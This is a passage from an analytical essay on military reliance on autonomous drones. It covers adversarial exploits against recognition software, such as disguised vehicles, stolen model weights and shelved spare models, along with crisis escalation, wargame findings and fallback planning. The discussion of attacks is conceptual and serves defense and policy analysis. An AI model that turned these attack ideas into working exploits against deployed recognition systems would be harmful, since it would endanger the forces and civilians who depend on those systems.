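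These incidents are evidence of shared software and services. None involved a recognition network that misread a target, and there is very little public evidence about how many weapons use the same trained model. Drones from rival companies could have the same weakness if their developers started from the same ready-made model, and attacks can also transfer between models trained separately.

The table below shows the estimated effect of variety on losses in the fleet of 1,000 drones. The average loss is 50 drones in every row. The last two rows divide the fleet into four groups of 250, each with its own program. In the last row, the four programs also share a component, with a 2 percent chance that a flaw in it disables the whole fleet.

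| Fleet | Chance of losing at least a quarter | At least half | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones fail independently | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| One program | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Four separate programs | 19% | 1.4% | 0.0006% |
| Four programs with a shared component | 13% | 2.5% | 2% |

Using four programs makes a moderate loss more likely, because more programs could contain a flaw. It also makes a total loss almost impossible, provided the programs really are separate. The shared component raises the chance of a total loss to 2 percent, which removes about two-fifths of that protection.

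These percentages are calculated as if flaws occurred at random. An enemy would look first for a weakness in the shared component or in the most widely used program. It would not have to disable the whole fleet. Armies tend to issue the same equipment throughout a unit to simplify training and spare parts, so even if the national fleet is varied, all the drones at the river crossing where the enemy plans to attack may be the same type.

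## Hidden exploits and the pressure to strike first

A government with a secret exploit that could blind all its neighbor's drones at a river crossing is stronger than the neighbor realizes, but it can't easily use the exploit as a threat. The neighbor won't back down over an exploit it doesn't know about. Explaining the exploit convincingly would show the neighbor's engineers what to fix, and the neighbor may think a hint is a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the "cyber commitment problem" in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2016). Their paper concerns hacking the networks that control nuclear weapons, and much of the research on secret advantages in a crisis is also about nuclear forces rather than drones.

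A secret can also keep two governments from a settlement that both would prefer to war. Suppose they dispute a province worth 100 to each of them. If one invades, it has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole province, and the war costs each side 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Then the potential invader's engineers find an exploit that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent, and it now expects 70 from fighting. The defender hasn't heard of the exploit and will concede no more than 60, so they fight.

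If the defender knew about the exploit but couldn't counter it, it would concede up to 90, and the two could settle somewhere between 70 and 90. But a defender that knew would retrain its drones' software, which would remove the invader's advantage. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore worry most about a compromise that the victim has not detected. Both governments then stand firm because only the invader knows about its advantage.

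### When states reveal a secret

Governments reveal some military secrets on purpose. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Green and Long (2020) argue that the choice depends on whether the government has another way of doing the same job and how easily the enemy could fix the weakness.

| | Enemy can fix it quickly | Enemy can fix it only slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Owner has no substitute | Conceal | Depends on the case |
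| Owner has other means | Depends on the case | Reveal |

The heated panels in the invented case belong in the top left cell because the neighbor has only one such exploit and retraining takes a couple of weeks.

In the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long illustrates the argument with American efforts to track Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles, which the US Navy did very well in the 1960s. The United States kept this ability secret because tracking gave it a warning of Soviet preparations for war that it could hardly get elsewhere, and because it expected the Soviets to fix the weakness easily if they learned of it. John Walker's spy ring in the US Navy revealed the secret to the Soviet Union, which then built missiles with a much longer range so that its submarines could stay close to home under the protection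 of other forces.

By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to find Soviet submarines. It now believed that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever they learned, and American admirals discussed the subject openly in Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets that the challenge was too great to overcome.

Long sees less value in revealing a secret during a crisis. The enemy may back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later, unless the side that revealed the secret has made its political gain permanent by then.

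Sometimes a government can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) describes how the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, by letting the Soviets learn that stealth worked while feeding them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also uses stealth aircraft to study how governments choose what to show. This would be harder to do with a flaw in a drone's classifier. If the defender's engineers saw proof that the drones overlook certain trucks, they would know to photograph those trucks, and they might not need to know anything more to fix the flaw.

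Allison and Herzog (2020), in *Correspondence*, replied to Green and Long by raising the risk of diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states. An owner that reveals an exploit may lose the use of it and also see rivals copy it, as Britain feared with Window. Even if the heated panels fool only one country's drones, a public demonstration would show every army that heat can mislead a classifier, and one of them might try the idea on the owner's drones.

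### Attacking before the exploit expires

An owner that expects to lose its exploit may decide to use it early. In the example, a war is worth 70 to the owner with a working exploit and 40 without one. If peace is worth 75, the owner has no reason to start a war. If the exploit would last forever, the owner could wait even when war seemed almost certain, because a later war would still be worth 70.

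Suppose the enemy's next software update has a 50 percent chance of breaking the exploit. A later war is then worth 55 on average. If the owner thinks there is a 40 percent chance of war even if it holds off, waiting is worth 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 55, or 67. Attacking at once is worth 70, so the owner would start the war even though it prefers peace.

| Chance that the update breaks the exploit | The owner attacks if it thinks war is more likely than |
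|---|---|
| 10% | 63% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 16% |

A crisis adds to the pressure to strike first. War looks more likely, and the enemy's engineers start checking and updating their software more often, so an unused exploit may soon stop working. In calmer times, an owner that is confident of peace has nothing to gain from attacking, even if its exploit will soon expire.

There is no clear public case of a government starting a war because a secret was about to stop working. Britain waited more than a year to use Window, and Israel waited more than a year to attack the Syrian missile batteries. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) adds that attackers may hold back to keep their access to an enemy's network, since an attack may reveal how they got in. That restraint is probably weakest when war seems close, because attackers have little reason to protect access they expect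 to lose soon.

### Trusting the exploit too much

In the province example, the invader was right that its exploit would work. Suppose instead that the exploit has only a 40 percent chance of working, and that if it fails the invader has only an even chance of victory. War is then worth an average of 52 to the invader, less than the 60 the defender would concede, so the two could settle. But if the invader mistakenly believes the chance is 90 percent, it expects 67 from war and attacks. The invader would attack only if it believed the chance was above two-thirds.

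Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a wargame with 580 players in 115 teams to study how people behave when they have an exploit of this kind. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbor had taken over a border region. In a second, more serious crisis, the neighbor invaded and was considering a nuclear attack. Some teams had a cyber exploit that could stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbor had such an exploit against them. For the remaining teams, either both applied or neither did.

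| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Teams with only the exploit used it 45 percent of the time in the first crisis and 82 percent in the second. Players most often said they wanted to limit the neighbor's ability to launch a nuclear attack, which is a different motive from the fear of losing the exploit. In the second crisis, 43 teams wrote plans for attacking the neighbor's nuclear forces. The cyber exploit was part of 39 of those plans, and 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes.

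Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. That explanation is only partly convincing, because the players had read that the exploit had "a high probability of success" and had reason to believe it. The teams that had no exploit provide better evidence of overconfidence. More than 30 percent of them still wrote one into their plans for the second crisis, with no information about whether it would work.

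The nuclear results also rest on few cases. Only 9 percent of games in the second crisis, about ten teams at most, included a nuclear attack. No opponent responded to the teams' moves, and judging by their listed backgrounds, few players had advised a head of government in a real crisis.

Secrecy may make overconfidence worse in real governments. Green and Long report that even in classified wargames, many participants are told nothing about how a secret capability works and have to trust that it does. One American wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". A president may be in much the same position. The engineer who knows that an exploit has never worked on the enemy's latest software may not be in the room, and the generals who are there may not be cleared to know enough to ask the right questions.

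### When the victim finds the compromise

*Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* (2023), a CSET brief by Wyatt Hoffman and Heeu Millie Kim, describes three ways an AI failure could widen a conflict between the United States and China. An attack on an AI system might have effects the attacker did not foresee and cause an escalation nobody chose. Leaders might act on false information from an insecure or badly trained AI system. Or they might discover that an enemy had compromised one of their systems and, if war already seemed close, escalate deliberately because they no longer knew which of their forces would work or survive.

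The last scenario also requires leaders to believe that their forces still work. A government that thinks its drones are already useless would be foolish to open a war with them. It has more reason to delay while its engineers retrain the software. The pressure to attack is greatest when a government still trusts its missiles, for example, but fears that the enemy is finding exploits in its systems one by one.

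Gartzke and Lindsay think the outcome depends on whether the victim can repair what it finds. A victim that cannot make the repair may conclude that it is weaker than it thought and compromise, or it may strike while it can. Repair restores the military balance, but the victim has still learned something about the other side's intentions, which may make the next dispute worse. Repair can also alarm the attacker. An attacker that sees the drones' software being rewritten knows that its exploit will stop working within days, as in the bottom row of the table on expiring exploits.

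The wargame suggests that victims are more cautious than this reasoning implies. No team with only the vulnerability used nuclear weapons, and no team's plan cited fear of the vulnerability as a reason to use them. In the first crisis, about 60 percent of players on the vulnerability-only teams said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so in the second.

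Their restraint may not carry over to conventional war. Many players said they wanted to avoid nuclear use at almost any cost, and few governments feel that way about drones and air strikes. Some teams responded to the vulnerability by automating nuclear launch or letting lower-ranking commanders order it. One told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command network, even if there had been no nuclear attack. Such a team is less likely to strike first on purpose but more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

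Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that the danger depends on how a state builds its networks. If most information or orders pass through a few central points, an attack on those points could do enough harm to give leaders a reason to use nuclear weapons deliberately. She considers attacks that undermine leaders' trust in their data the most dangerous. A drone fleet that gets its software from a single update server has a similar central point, although its owner stands to lose much less than a nuclear deterrent.

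### Canopy Wing

The Eastern bloc made such a discovery during the Cold War, when an East German intelligence officer obtained classified documents about Canopy Wing, allegedly from someone inside NATO. Canopy Wing was reportedly an American program for disrupting Soviet military communications, including those that controlled nuclear forces. Green and Long, relying on East German intelligence sources, date the program to the early 1980s.

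According to a 2014 article by Benjamin Fischer, which Gartzke and Lindsay cite, the program included microscopic carbon fibers to short-circuit equipment and jamming immediately before an attack to stop the Soviets from ordering a counterattack. Computers would imitate the voices of Soviet controllers to give false orders to aircraft and submarines, and precision weapons would destroy command bunkers. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the program was meant to support a first strike, because jamming alone would have achieved little. Soviet commanders would soon have restored their communications and expected the worst, so the United States would have had only one chance to use it.

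Lindsay reports that Warsaw Pact officials later said the program "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". They already feared a surprise attack. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* documents Project RYaN, a joint Soviet and East German intelligence effort from 1981 to 1989 to detect preparations for a Western nuclear strike. The stolen papers probably added to that fear, but no public evidence shows that they brought the Soviet Union closer to striking first. Green and Long think the Soviet Union may have fixed the weaknesses in its strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s.

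This evidence is thin, because most of it comes from the Eastern side, whose intelligence officers had reason to portray NATO as aggressive, and because a list of planned features does not show which of them the United States could use. But if the accounts are roughly right, the Soviet Union reacted to Canopy Wing much as it had to the news about its submarines, by repairing the weakness. It had several years to do so, and it had thousands of nuclear weapons. A country that found a flaw in its drones a week before an expected invasion would lack both the time and the arsenal.

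### Doubt, suspicion and replacement exploits

Some of the same uncertainties could make a crisis safer. *Article Review 145* (Holmes 2020), a review of Green and Long's article, warns that a secret weapon may perform badly or fail if its users never practice with it under realistic conditions. A leader who took this seriously would seldom be two-thirds sure that an untried exploit would work against a retrained classifier, and so would accept the settlement in the province example. The wargame is the main reason to doubt that leaders will be so careful. Most players who had the exploit used it, even though they knew that nobody could say how long it would last.

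Mutual suspicion might help too. If both governments doubt their own drones, neither will plan a quick victory that depends on them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that such fears may make states more careful, but they expect governments to underestimate how vulnerable they are. Suspicion on only one side could have the opposite effect, because a rival that noticed the hesitation might see an opportunity. The effect also depends on what a government distrusts. The wargame teams that automated nuclear launch did so to manage without communications they distrusted, but a government that distrusted its recognition software would have reason to put people back in charge.

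A government that can find new exploits quickly has less reason to fear losing an old one. Suppose the owner in the earlier example has an 80 percent chance of replacing a broken exploit before war comes. Its chance of having to fight without one falls from 50 percent to 10 percent. It will then attack early only if it thinks war is more than 63 percent likely, whereas before the threshold was 25 percent.

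Faster discovery has other effects, however. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, considers how AI might change dozens of commonly claimed features of cyber conflict, including that attackers can quickly regenerate their capabilities, but also that those capabilities are short-lived and likely to be first-strike weapons. He finds no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Defenders can use AI too, and attackers still need a recent copy of a drone's software to replace an exploit against it. Quick replacement is therefore more likely to reduce the pressure to strike first in a contest over ordinary computer networks than in one over weapons stored during peacetime.

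### Whether anyone could verify a promise

Hoffman and Kim want the United States to commit to restraint in attacking AI systems where the risk of escalation is high, and to encourage China to do the same. They also suggest that the United States explain the safeguards on its own AI and work with other countries on technical safeguards. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, published *AI and International Security* (2023), which classifies the risks of AI, including deliberate attacks on how a system learns or acts. The 2023 report lays groundwork for confidence-building measures, steps such as exchanging information that make rivals less suspicious of each other.

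A promise not to possess exploits would be nearly impossible to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an exploit may be a single file or something a few engineers know. Inspectors could search a laboratory without proving that no copy existed elsewhere. A state that showed them its exploits would also risk revealing them to the country it meant to use them against, so it would have little reason to cooperate. Lindsay objects that this kind of arms control asks governments to promise not to lie, and that such a promise is itself a good cover for lying.

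A promise not to use exploits against certain targets, such as the AI that helps detect a nuclear attack, would be slightly easier to check, because a violation might be discovered afterward. But the victim might be unable to tell an attack from a malfunction. Spying on a network also looks much like preparing to disable it, and few governments would agree to stop spying. Schneider and colleagues conclude that leaders would have to restrain themselves with no real way to check that their rivals were doing the same.

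Some useful steps don't depend on a rival's honesty. Gartzke and Lindsay would at least require the president and the defense secretary to understand and approve any cyber operation against nuclear command networks. Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes, so an attacker is less sure it can disable them. Gartzke and Lindsay add that such measures deter an attack only if the rival knows about them. A country can't prove its drones have no hidden flaw, but it can invite foreign officers to watch its army defend a river crossing in an exercise with the drones switched off.

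## How far to rely on autonomy in the first battles

An army that can hold a river crossing with its drones switched off still has to decide how much of its budget to spend on them. Buying only a few would give up most of the benefit of autonomy, but if the army buys little else, one exploit could leave it almost defenseless at the start of a war.

### A worked example

No published study contains this example, and its numbers are illustrative. Suppose an army would have a strength of 1 if it spent its whole budget on crewed equipment, such as tanks and artillery. Autonomous systems are 1.5 times as effective for the same money. The army spends a share *a* of its budget on them, and there is a chance *q* that an exploit disables them all on the first day.

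If the autonomous systems work, the army's strength is (1 − a) + 1.5a, or 1 + 0.5a. If they fail, only the crewed equipment is left, with a strength of 1 − a. Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives

Expected strength = 1 + 0.5a − 1.5aq

Spending more on autonomy raises this average whenever q is below one-third. An army that cared only about the average would then buy only autonomous systems. If q were 10 percent, its expected strength would be 1.35, but it would have a 10 percent chance of starting the war with no working weapons.

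Now suppose the army needs at least 60 percent of its baseline strength to survive the opening. Then 1 − a must be at least 0.6, so a cannot exceed 40 percent. The limit doesn't depend on q, so cutting the chance of failure from 20 percent to 2 percent would not raise it. But staying within the limit lowers the army's expected strength. With q at 10 percent, it is 1.14 at the limit, compared with 1.35 without the limit.

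No peacetime test can show that q is as low as one in a million when an enemy may be withholding an exploit. If q were that low, a strict limit would be foolish, because every army accepts small risks of defeat from other causes.

The chance of failure probably also rises with reliance, since an enemy has more reason to look for a weakness in systems that make up most of a force. Suppose the chance of failure, q, is 0.3 times the autonomous share, a, so that it reaches 30 percent at full reliance. Buying only autonomous systems still beats buying none, with an expected strength of 1.05. But even with no minimum strength required, the best share is now about 56 percent, which gives an expected strength of 1.14.

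### If the failure lasts days instead of weeks

So far, the failure in the example has lasted for the whole opening battle. If the battle lasts two weeks and engineers restore the autonomous systems after d days, the army loses them for only d/14 of the battle, so the last term of the formula becomes 1.5aq × d/14. The army may also be able to survive briefly on less than 60 percent of its baseline strength by giving up ground. The minimum strengths below are guesses.

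| Failure lasts | Full reliance wins on average if q is below | Minimum strength until the repair | Largest safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 33% | 60% | 40% |
| 7 days | 67% | 45% | 55% |
| 3 days | Any value | 30% | 70% |

With a three-day failure, full reliance gives the highest average strength even if the failure is certain, because 11 days at a strength of 1.5 average out to 1.18 over the two weeks. But few armies would survive the three days at zero. The minimum strength an army needs matters more than the average, and it depends on the terrain. An army with 200 kilometers of empty country behind it can retreat for three days. One defending a river just outside its capital may need its minimum of 60 percent from the first morning, in which case a quick repair does not raise the limit on reliance at all.

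### How long a repair takes

Zhang and colleagues at RAND divided recovery from an attack on AI into steps and gave a rough time for each.

| Step | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Notice the attack | Highly variable |
| Develop a software fix, a countermeasure or new tactics | Days to weeks |
| Send out new software | Hours |
| Train people in new methods | Weeks |

They drew on the radar war of the 1940s, in which each side gained by quickly recognizing that the enemy had defeated one of its devices, then withdrawing and replacing it.

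An army that noticed an attack within a day, prepared a fix in five days and sent it out overnight would have working drones again in about a week. If noticing the attack took three days and preparing the fix took three weeks, recovery would take about three and a half weeks.

Recent wars have often moved faster than that. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and Israel and Iran for 12 days that June. The 1973 war lasted 19 days, but Egyptian troops had secured their bridgeheads across the canal in the first day or so. American strikes on Iran in 2026 lasted at least 38 days, long enough for even a slow repair. A software fix would therefore arrive in time for many wars but too late for most opening battles.

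Training people may take less time than the estimated weeks, since Israeli tank crews changed their tactics within days in 1973. The estimate of hours to send out software may be too low, because an enemy that has prepared an exploit will probably also jam or hack the networks that carry updates. Machines that have crashed may also be unable to receive a fix, and after the CrowdStrike failure people had to repair them by hand.

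### Reserves and staged attacks

An army can hold part of its autonomous force out of the first battle. If the reserve runs the same software as the drones at the front, it has the same weakness, but it survives and can be patched once a fix is ready. Holding drones back is most useful against an exploit that makes them reveal their positions or attack their own side, because drones in storage do neither.

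A reserve can also protect against the exploit itself if its software differs from anything the enemy has studied. The army would have to train that software separately and never fly it where an enemy might watch it or recover a crashed drone. Crews would therefore get little realistic practice with it, which is also a drawback of wartime reserve modes.

Either kind of reserve weakens the opening defense. In the worked example, an army at the 40 percent limit has a strength of 1.2 when everything works. If it holds back a third of its autonomous systems, its strength in the first battle falls to 1.0, the same as if it had bought only crewed equipment.

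The army could instead commit its drones in stages. Suppose it plans to launch 2,000 on the first day. It sends 200, studies the results and then decides whether to send the rest. If the first 200 crash or attack decoys, it still has the other 1,800.

This works only if somebody can tell within hours that the first wave has failed. An enemy that expects a trial wave can also let it succeed, by sending a few trucks ahead without heated panels and saving the panels for the main column. And if the army needs six hours to study the first results, the column may be across the river before the other 1,800 drones take off.

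### Pilots and simpler modes

A drone whose recognition software fails may still be useful if a person can fly it. By CSIS's figures, drones reach their target about a fifth as often without autonomous navigation as with it, so a piloted drone might keep about a fifth of its effectiveness. In the worked example, a failed system would then be worth 0.3 instead of 0, and the largest safe share would rise from 40 to 57 percent.

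The equipment for this can be cheap. According to Steckler, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. If the module fails, the army still has an ordinary piloted drone.

Keeping enough pilots who can fly by hand takes more training. CSIS found that people can learn to operate drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, while flying by hand used to take many hours of practice. An army that shortens its courses to match will save a lot of time, but its operators will not be able to take over when the software fails.

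Pilots also need a working link to their drones. ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, points out that autonomy is most valuable when communications are cut, which is also when no person can step in. An enemy with a good exploit would therefore probably use it together with jamming. Fiber-optic cable avoids jamming, but each drone has to carry its own spool.

Without a link, a drone can fall back on a simpler mode, such as flying to a position on a map and striking it. This mode needs no recognition software, so disguising the target would not affect it. It works against a bridge or a supply depot but not against a truck that has moved since the drone took off.

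ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for defenses that must react instantly. A drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers about 140 meters in that time. CSIS reports that Ukrainian drones lock on from an average of one kilometer away, so a five-second delay would seldom make them lose the target. The delay would protect against attacks on the wrong targets, but it would not help if the software failed to detect a truck, because no one would be prompted to make a decision.

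### Spot checks and exercises without autonomy

A spot check might reveal the truck. According to Zhang and colleagues, whether people notice an attack depends partly on luck and partly on how often they check the software's work. Suppose 5 percent of the pictures that the drones classify as empty road contain a disguised vehicle. Someone who checks 10 of those pictures at random has a 40 percent chance of seeing at least one disguised vehicle. Checking 50 raises the chance to 92 percent.

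Checking fifty pictures takes perhaps half an hour. Sending them back through jamming is harder, so an army might put fiber-optic cables on a few drones in each wave. It should also check pictures of reported hits, because some of those hits may be on decoys.

Spot checks can be valuable at very low cost because they shorten the first and least predictable step of recovery, which is noticing the failure. They do not prevent or repair it. If the army in the table above noticed an attack on the first day instead of the fifth, a week-long failure might last three days. Frequent checks could also discourage some deceptions. Zhang and colleagues doubt that an enemy would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the defender spotted each version within a few days.

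An exercise in which the umpires suddenly declare all autonomy lost also shows which jobs people can no longer do without software, and gives them practice at those jobs. A headquarters might discover that nobody remembers how to plan artillery fire without the program that ranks targets. The umpires can announce the effect of an enemy exploit without having to imagine the exploit itself.

Such exercises take time away from learning to use autonomy well. If the systems fail in every exercise, troops may also conclude that they never work. Owen Daniels (2026) argues in *AI and autonomy in contested operations* that American troops should learn to use AI with "earned confidence rather than reflexive doubt". An army could address that concern by declaring autonomy lost in perhaps one exercise in four, without telling the crews in advance which one.

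### Spare models kept unused

An army could also keep a spare version of its recognition software and switch to it if the enemy stole or defeated the first. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of this defense, which they call "shelved models". The defender divides its training pictures into several parts, trains a separate model on each, then uses one model and stores the rest. If it learns that somebody has stolen the weights of the model in use, it switches to a stored one, and the thief has to attack a model he has not seen.

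Dividing the training pictures among three models weakened every model. Under an attack by someone without access to the software, a single model trained on all the pictures was right 18 percent of the time, while three models each trained on a third of the pictures were right only 10–12 percent of the time.

Against an attacker who had stolen the weights, the full model was right 8 percent of the time. Switching to a shelved model would therefore gain two to four percentage points of accuracy if the weights had been stolen, and lose six to eight if they had not. On these figures, the defense is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above 60–80 percent and the defender always finds out in time. RAND's researchers similarly recommend it only when theft is very likely. But these differences hardly matter in this test, because none of these models did much better than random guessing.

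A better plan might be to train each spare on all the pictures, with different random numbers or a different design. This avoids the loss from dividing the data, though it makes the spares more alike. The attack on Google's Gmail classifier worked much less often after such a change in the random numbers, which suggests that even small differences can help. But no spare will help against the heated panels if none of the training pictures showed anything similar.

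The RAND team also tried scrambling each picture, in a way an attacker would struggle to copy, before the software classified it. This made attacks much less effective, but accuracy in normal use fell by 20 percent. An army might accept that loss for the first few days of a war and then return to the normal version. It could also vary the software's design and update it often.

### The case for heavy reliance

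A limit of 40 percent protects the army if its own software fails but may leave it too weak to beat the enemy. Suppose a rival has invested so heavily in autonomy that the army needs a strength of 1.3 to stop an invasion. The army then has to spend at least 60 percent of its budget on autonomous systems, since 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 is 1.3. An army that stays at 40 percent will survive the first day, but it will lose the war even if all its equipment works. With q at 10 percent, an army at 60 percent has a 90 percent chance of stopping the invasion, which many governments would prefer to certain defeat.

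Branko Ruzic argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (2026) that America's rivals are already moving faster. Western weapons programs usually take five to ten years, he writes, while the Russian makers of the Lancet attack drone respond to problems at the front within weeks. He also describes a Chinese doctrine called "dissipative warfare", which treats the time Western forces spend on certification and human review as a weakness to exploit. If he is right, every safeguard that slows a decision puts Western forces at some military disadvantage.

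Some of this evidence is weak. The Lancet's claimed hit rate of 77.7 percent comes from Russia, and the drone's failure rates are secret. Ruzic acknowledges that he has to infer from outside signs how China buys military AI. Russia and Ukraine reached their present speed only after the war began, so their example supports quick repair more clearly than it supports relying heavily on autonomy on the first day.

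But Steckler gives a reason not to wait for a war before building autonomous forces. He thinks a conflict with China would remove many bureaucratic obstacles, but an army would still need factories, parts made outside China, and new doctrine and training. It may not have time for that in the next war. An army can buy many autonomous systems early and still plan to survive the first battle without them, though it then has to pay for both.

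Jamming strengthens the case. Daniels advises American forces to assume that most future operations will take place with poor connections or none. If autonomous systems are e times as effective as the alternative, full reliance does better on average whenever q is below 1 − 1/e. With the original e of 1.5, that threshold is one-third. If the only alternative is a piloted drone that jamming has made a fifth as effective as an autonomous one, e is 5 and the threshold rises to 80 percent. An army usually has other alternatives, such as artillery, mines and fiber-optic drones, so the true threshold is probably between one-third and 80 percent.

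Finally, crewed forces can also fail suddenly, as Israel's tanks in the Sinai did in 1973. Suppose a surprise halves the strength of the crewed equipment but leaves the autonomous systems unaffected. The army's strength is then 0.5 × (1 − a) + 1.5a, or 0.5 + a. An army with no autonomous systems would fall to 50 percent, and keeping at least 60 percent requires spending at least 10 percent of the budget on autonomy. An army that wants to survive either surprise, though not both at once, should therefore choose a share between 10 and 40 percent.

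### American and Ukrainian plans in 2026

The United States has chosen to adopt military AI quickly. In a January memorandum, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the military to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not fixed by law. In June, President Trump also directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

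Some of Hegseth's orders would make a withheld exploit less dangerous. He wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their release, which would give an enemy little time to use an exploit against any one version. He also requires designs that let the military replace a single component quickly. But each new model brings flaws that nobody has had time to find. The memorandum also sets no limit on how far a force may depend on AI and requires no fallback.

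Hegseth also ordered a funding review for exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI". An exercise that begins with AI and then declares it lost should meet that standard, but a cautious commander might not want to have to defend it. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that lessons from current wars are reaching American training slowly and incompletely.

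The main American rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from before this push. It requires a review of new weapons and says commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't clearly define that phrase. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would write the review into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would also require a way for people to take manual control and tests against "adaptive adversaries". It would also create a database of failures and near misses.

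The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to do much of this work, but the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Steckler warns that deeply cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use AI.

The military also plans to put its scattered drone programs under a single headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating. Congress still has to authorize it. The command could ensure that the services keep separate software and adequate reserves, or it could buy the same software for all of them. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English longbows defeated a larger French army in 1415, though Vincent notes that France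 won the war.

Ukraine's long-term aim is more ambitious. CSIS found that Ukrainian commanders broadly agreed that unmanned systems should replace soldiers in direct combat, though they had not written this into a formal strategy. Ruzic reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the defense minister, imagines robots doing all the fighting. In practice, Ukraine keeps people in charge of decisions to attack and lets operators override the software. In December 2024, it attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and drones that people controlled remotely.

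Several Ukrainian practices would also help against a withheld exploit. Ukrainian companies train small models on small sets of pictures, so they can retrain them quickly. They encrypt the software on their drones, which makes it harder for Russia to copy from a wreck, although Russian engineers could still show pictures to a working captured drone. Developers work close to the units that use their software and send out updates during the fighting.

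Ruzic doubts that a country at peace could copy this system, because Ukrainians accept its risks only while their survival is at stake. Ukraine's engineers also learn from failures as Russian troops try to deceive its drones every day, an advantage no peacetime army can get. Russia could still be saving an exploit for a major offensive, but Ukraine would face it with pilots who had recent practice flying by hand.
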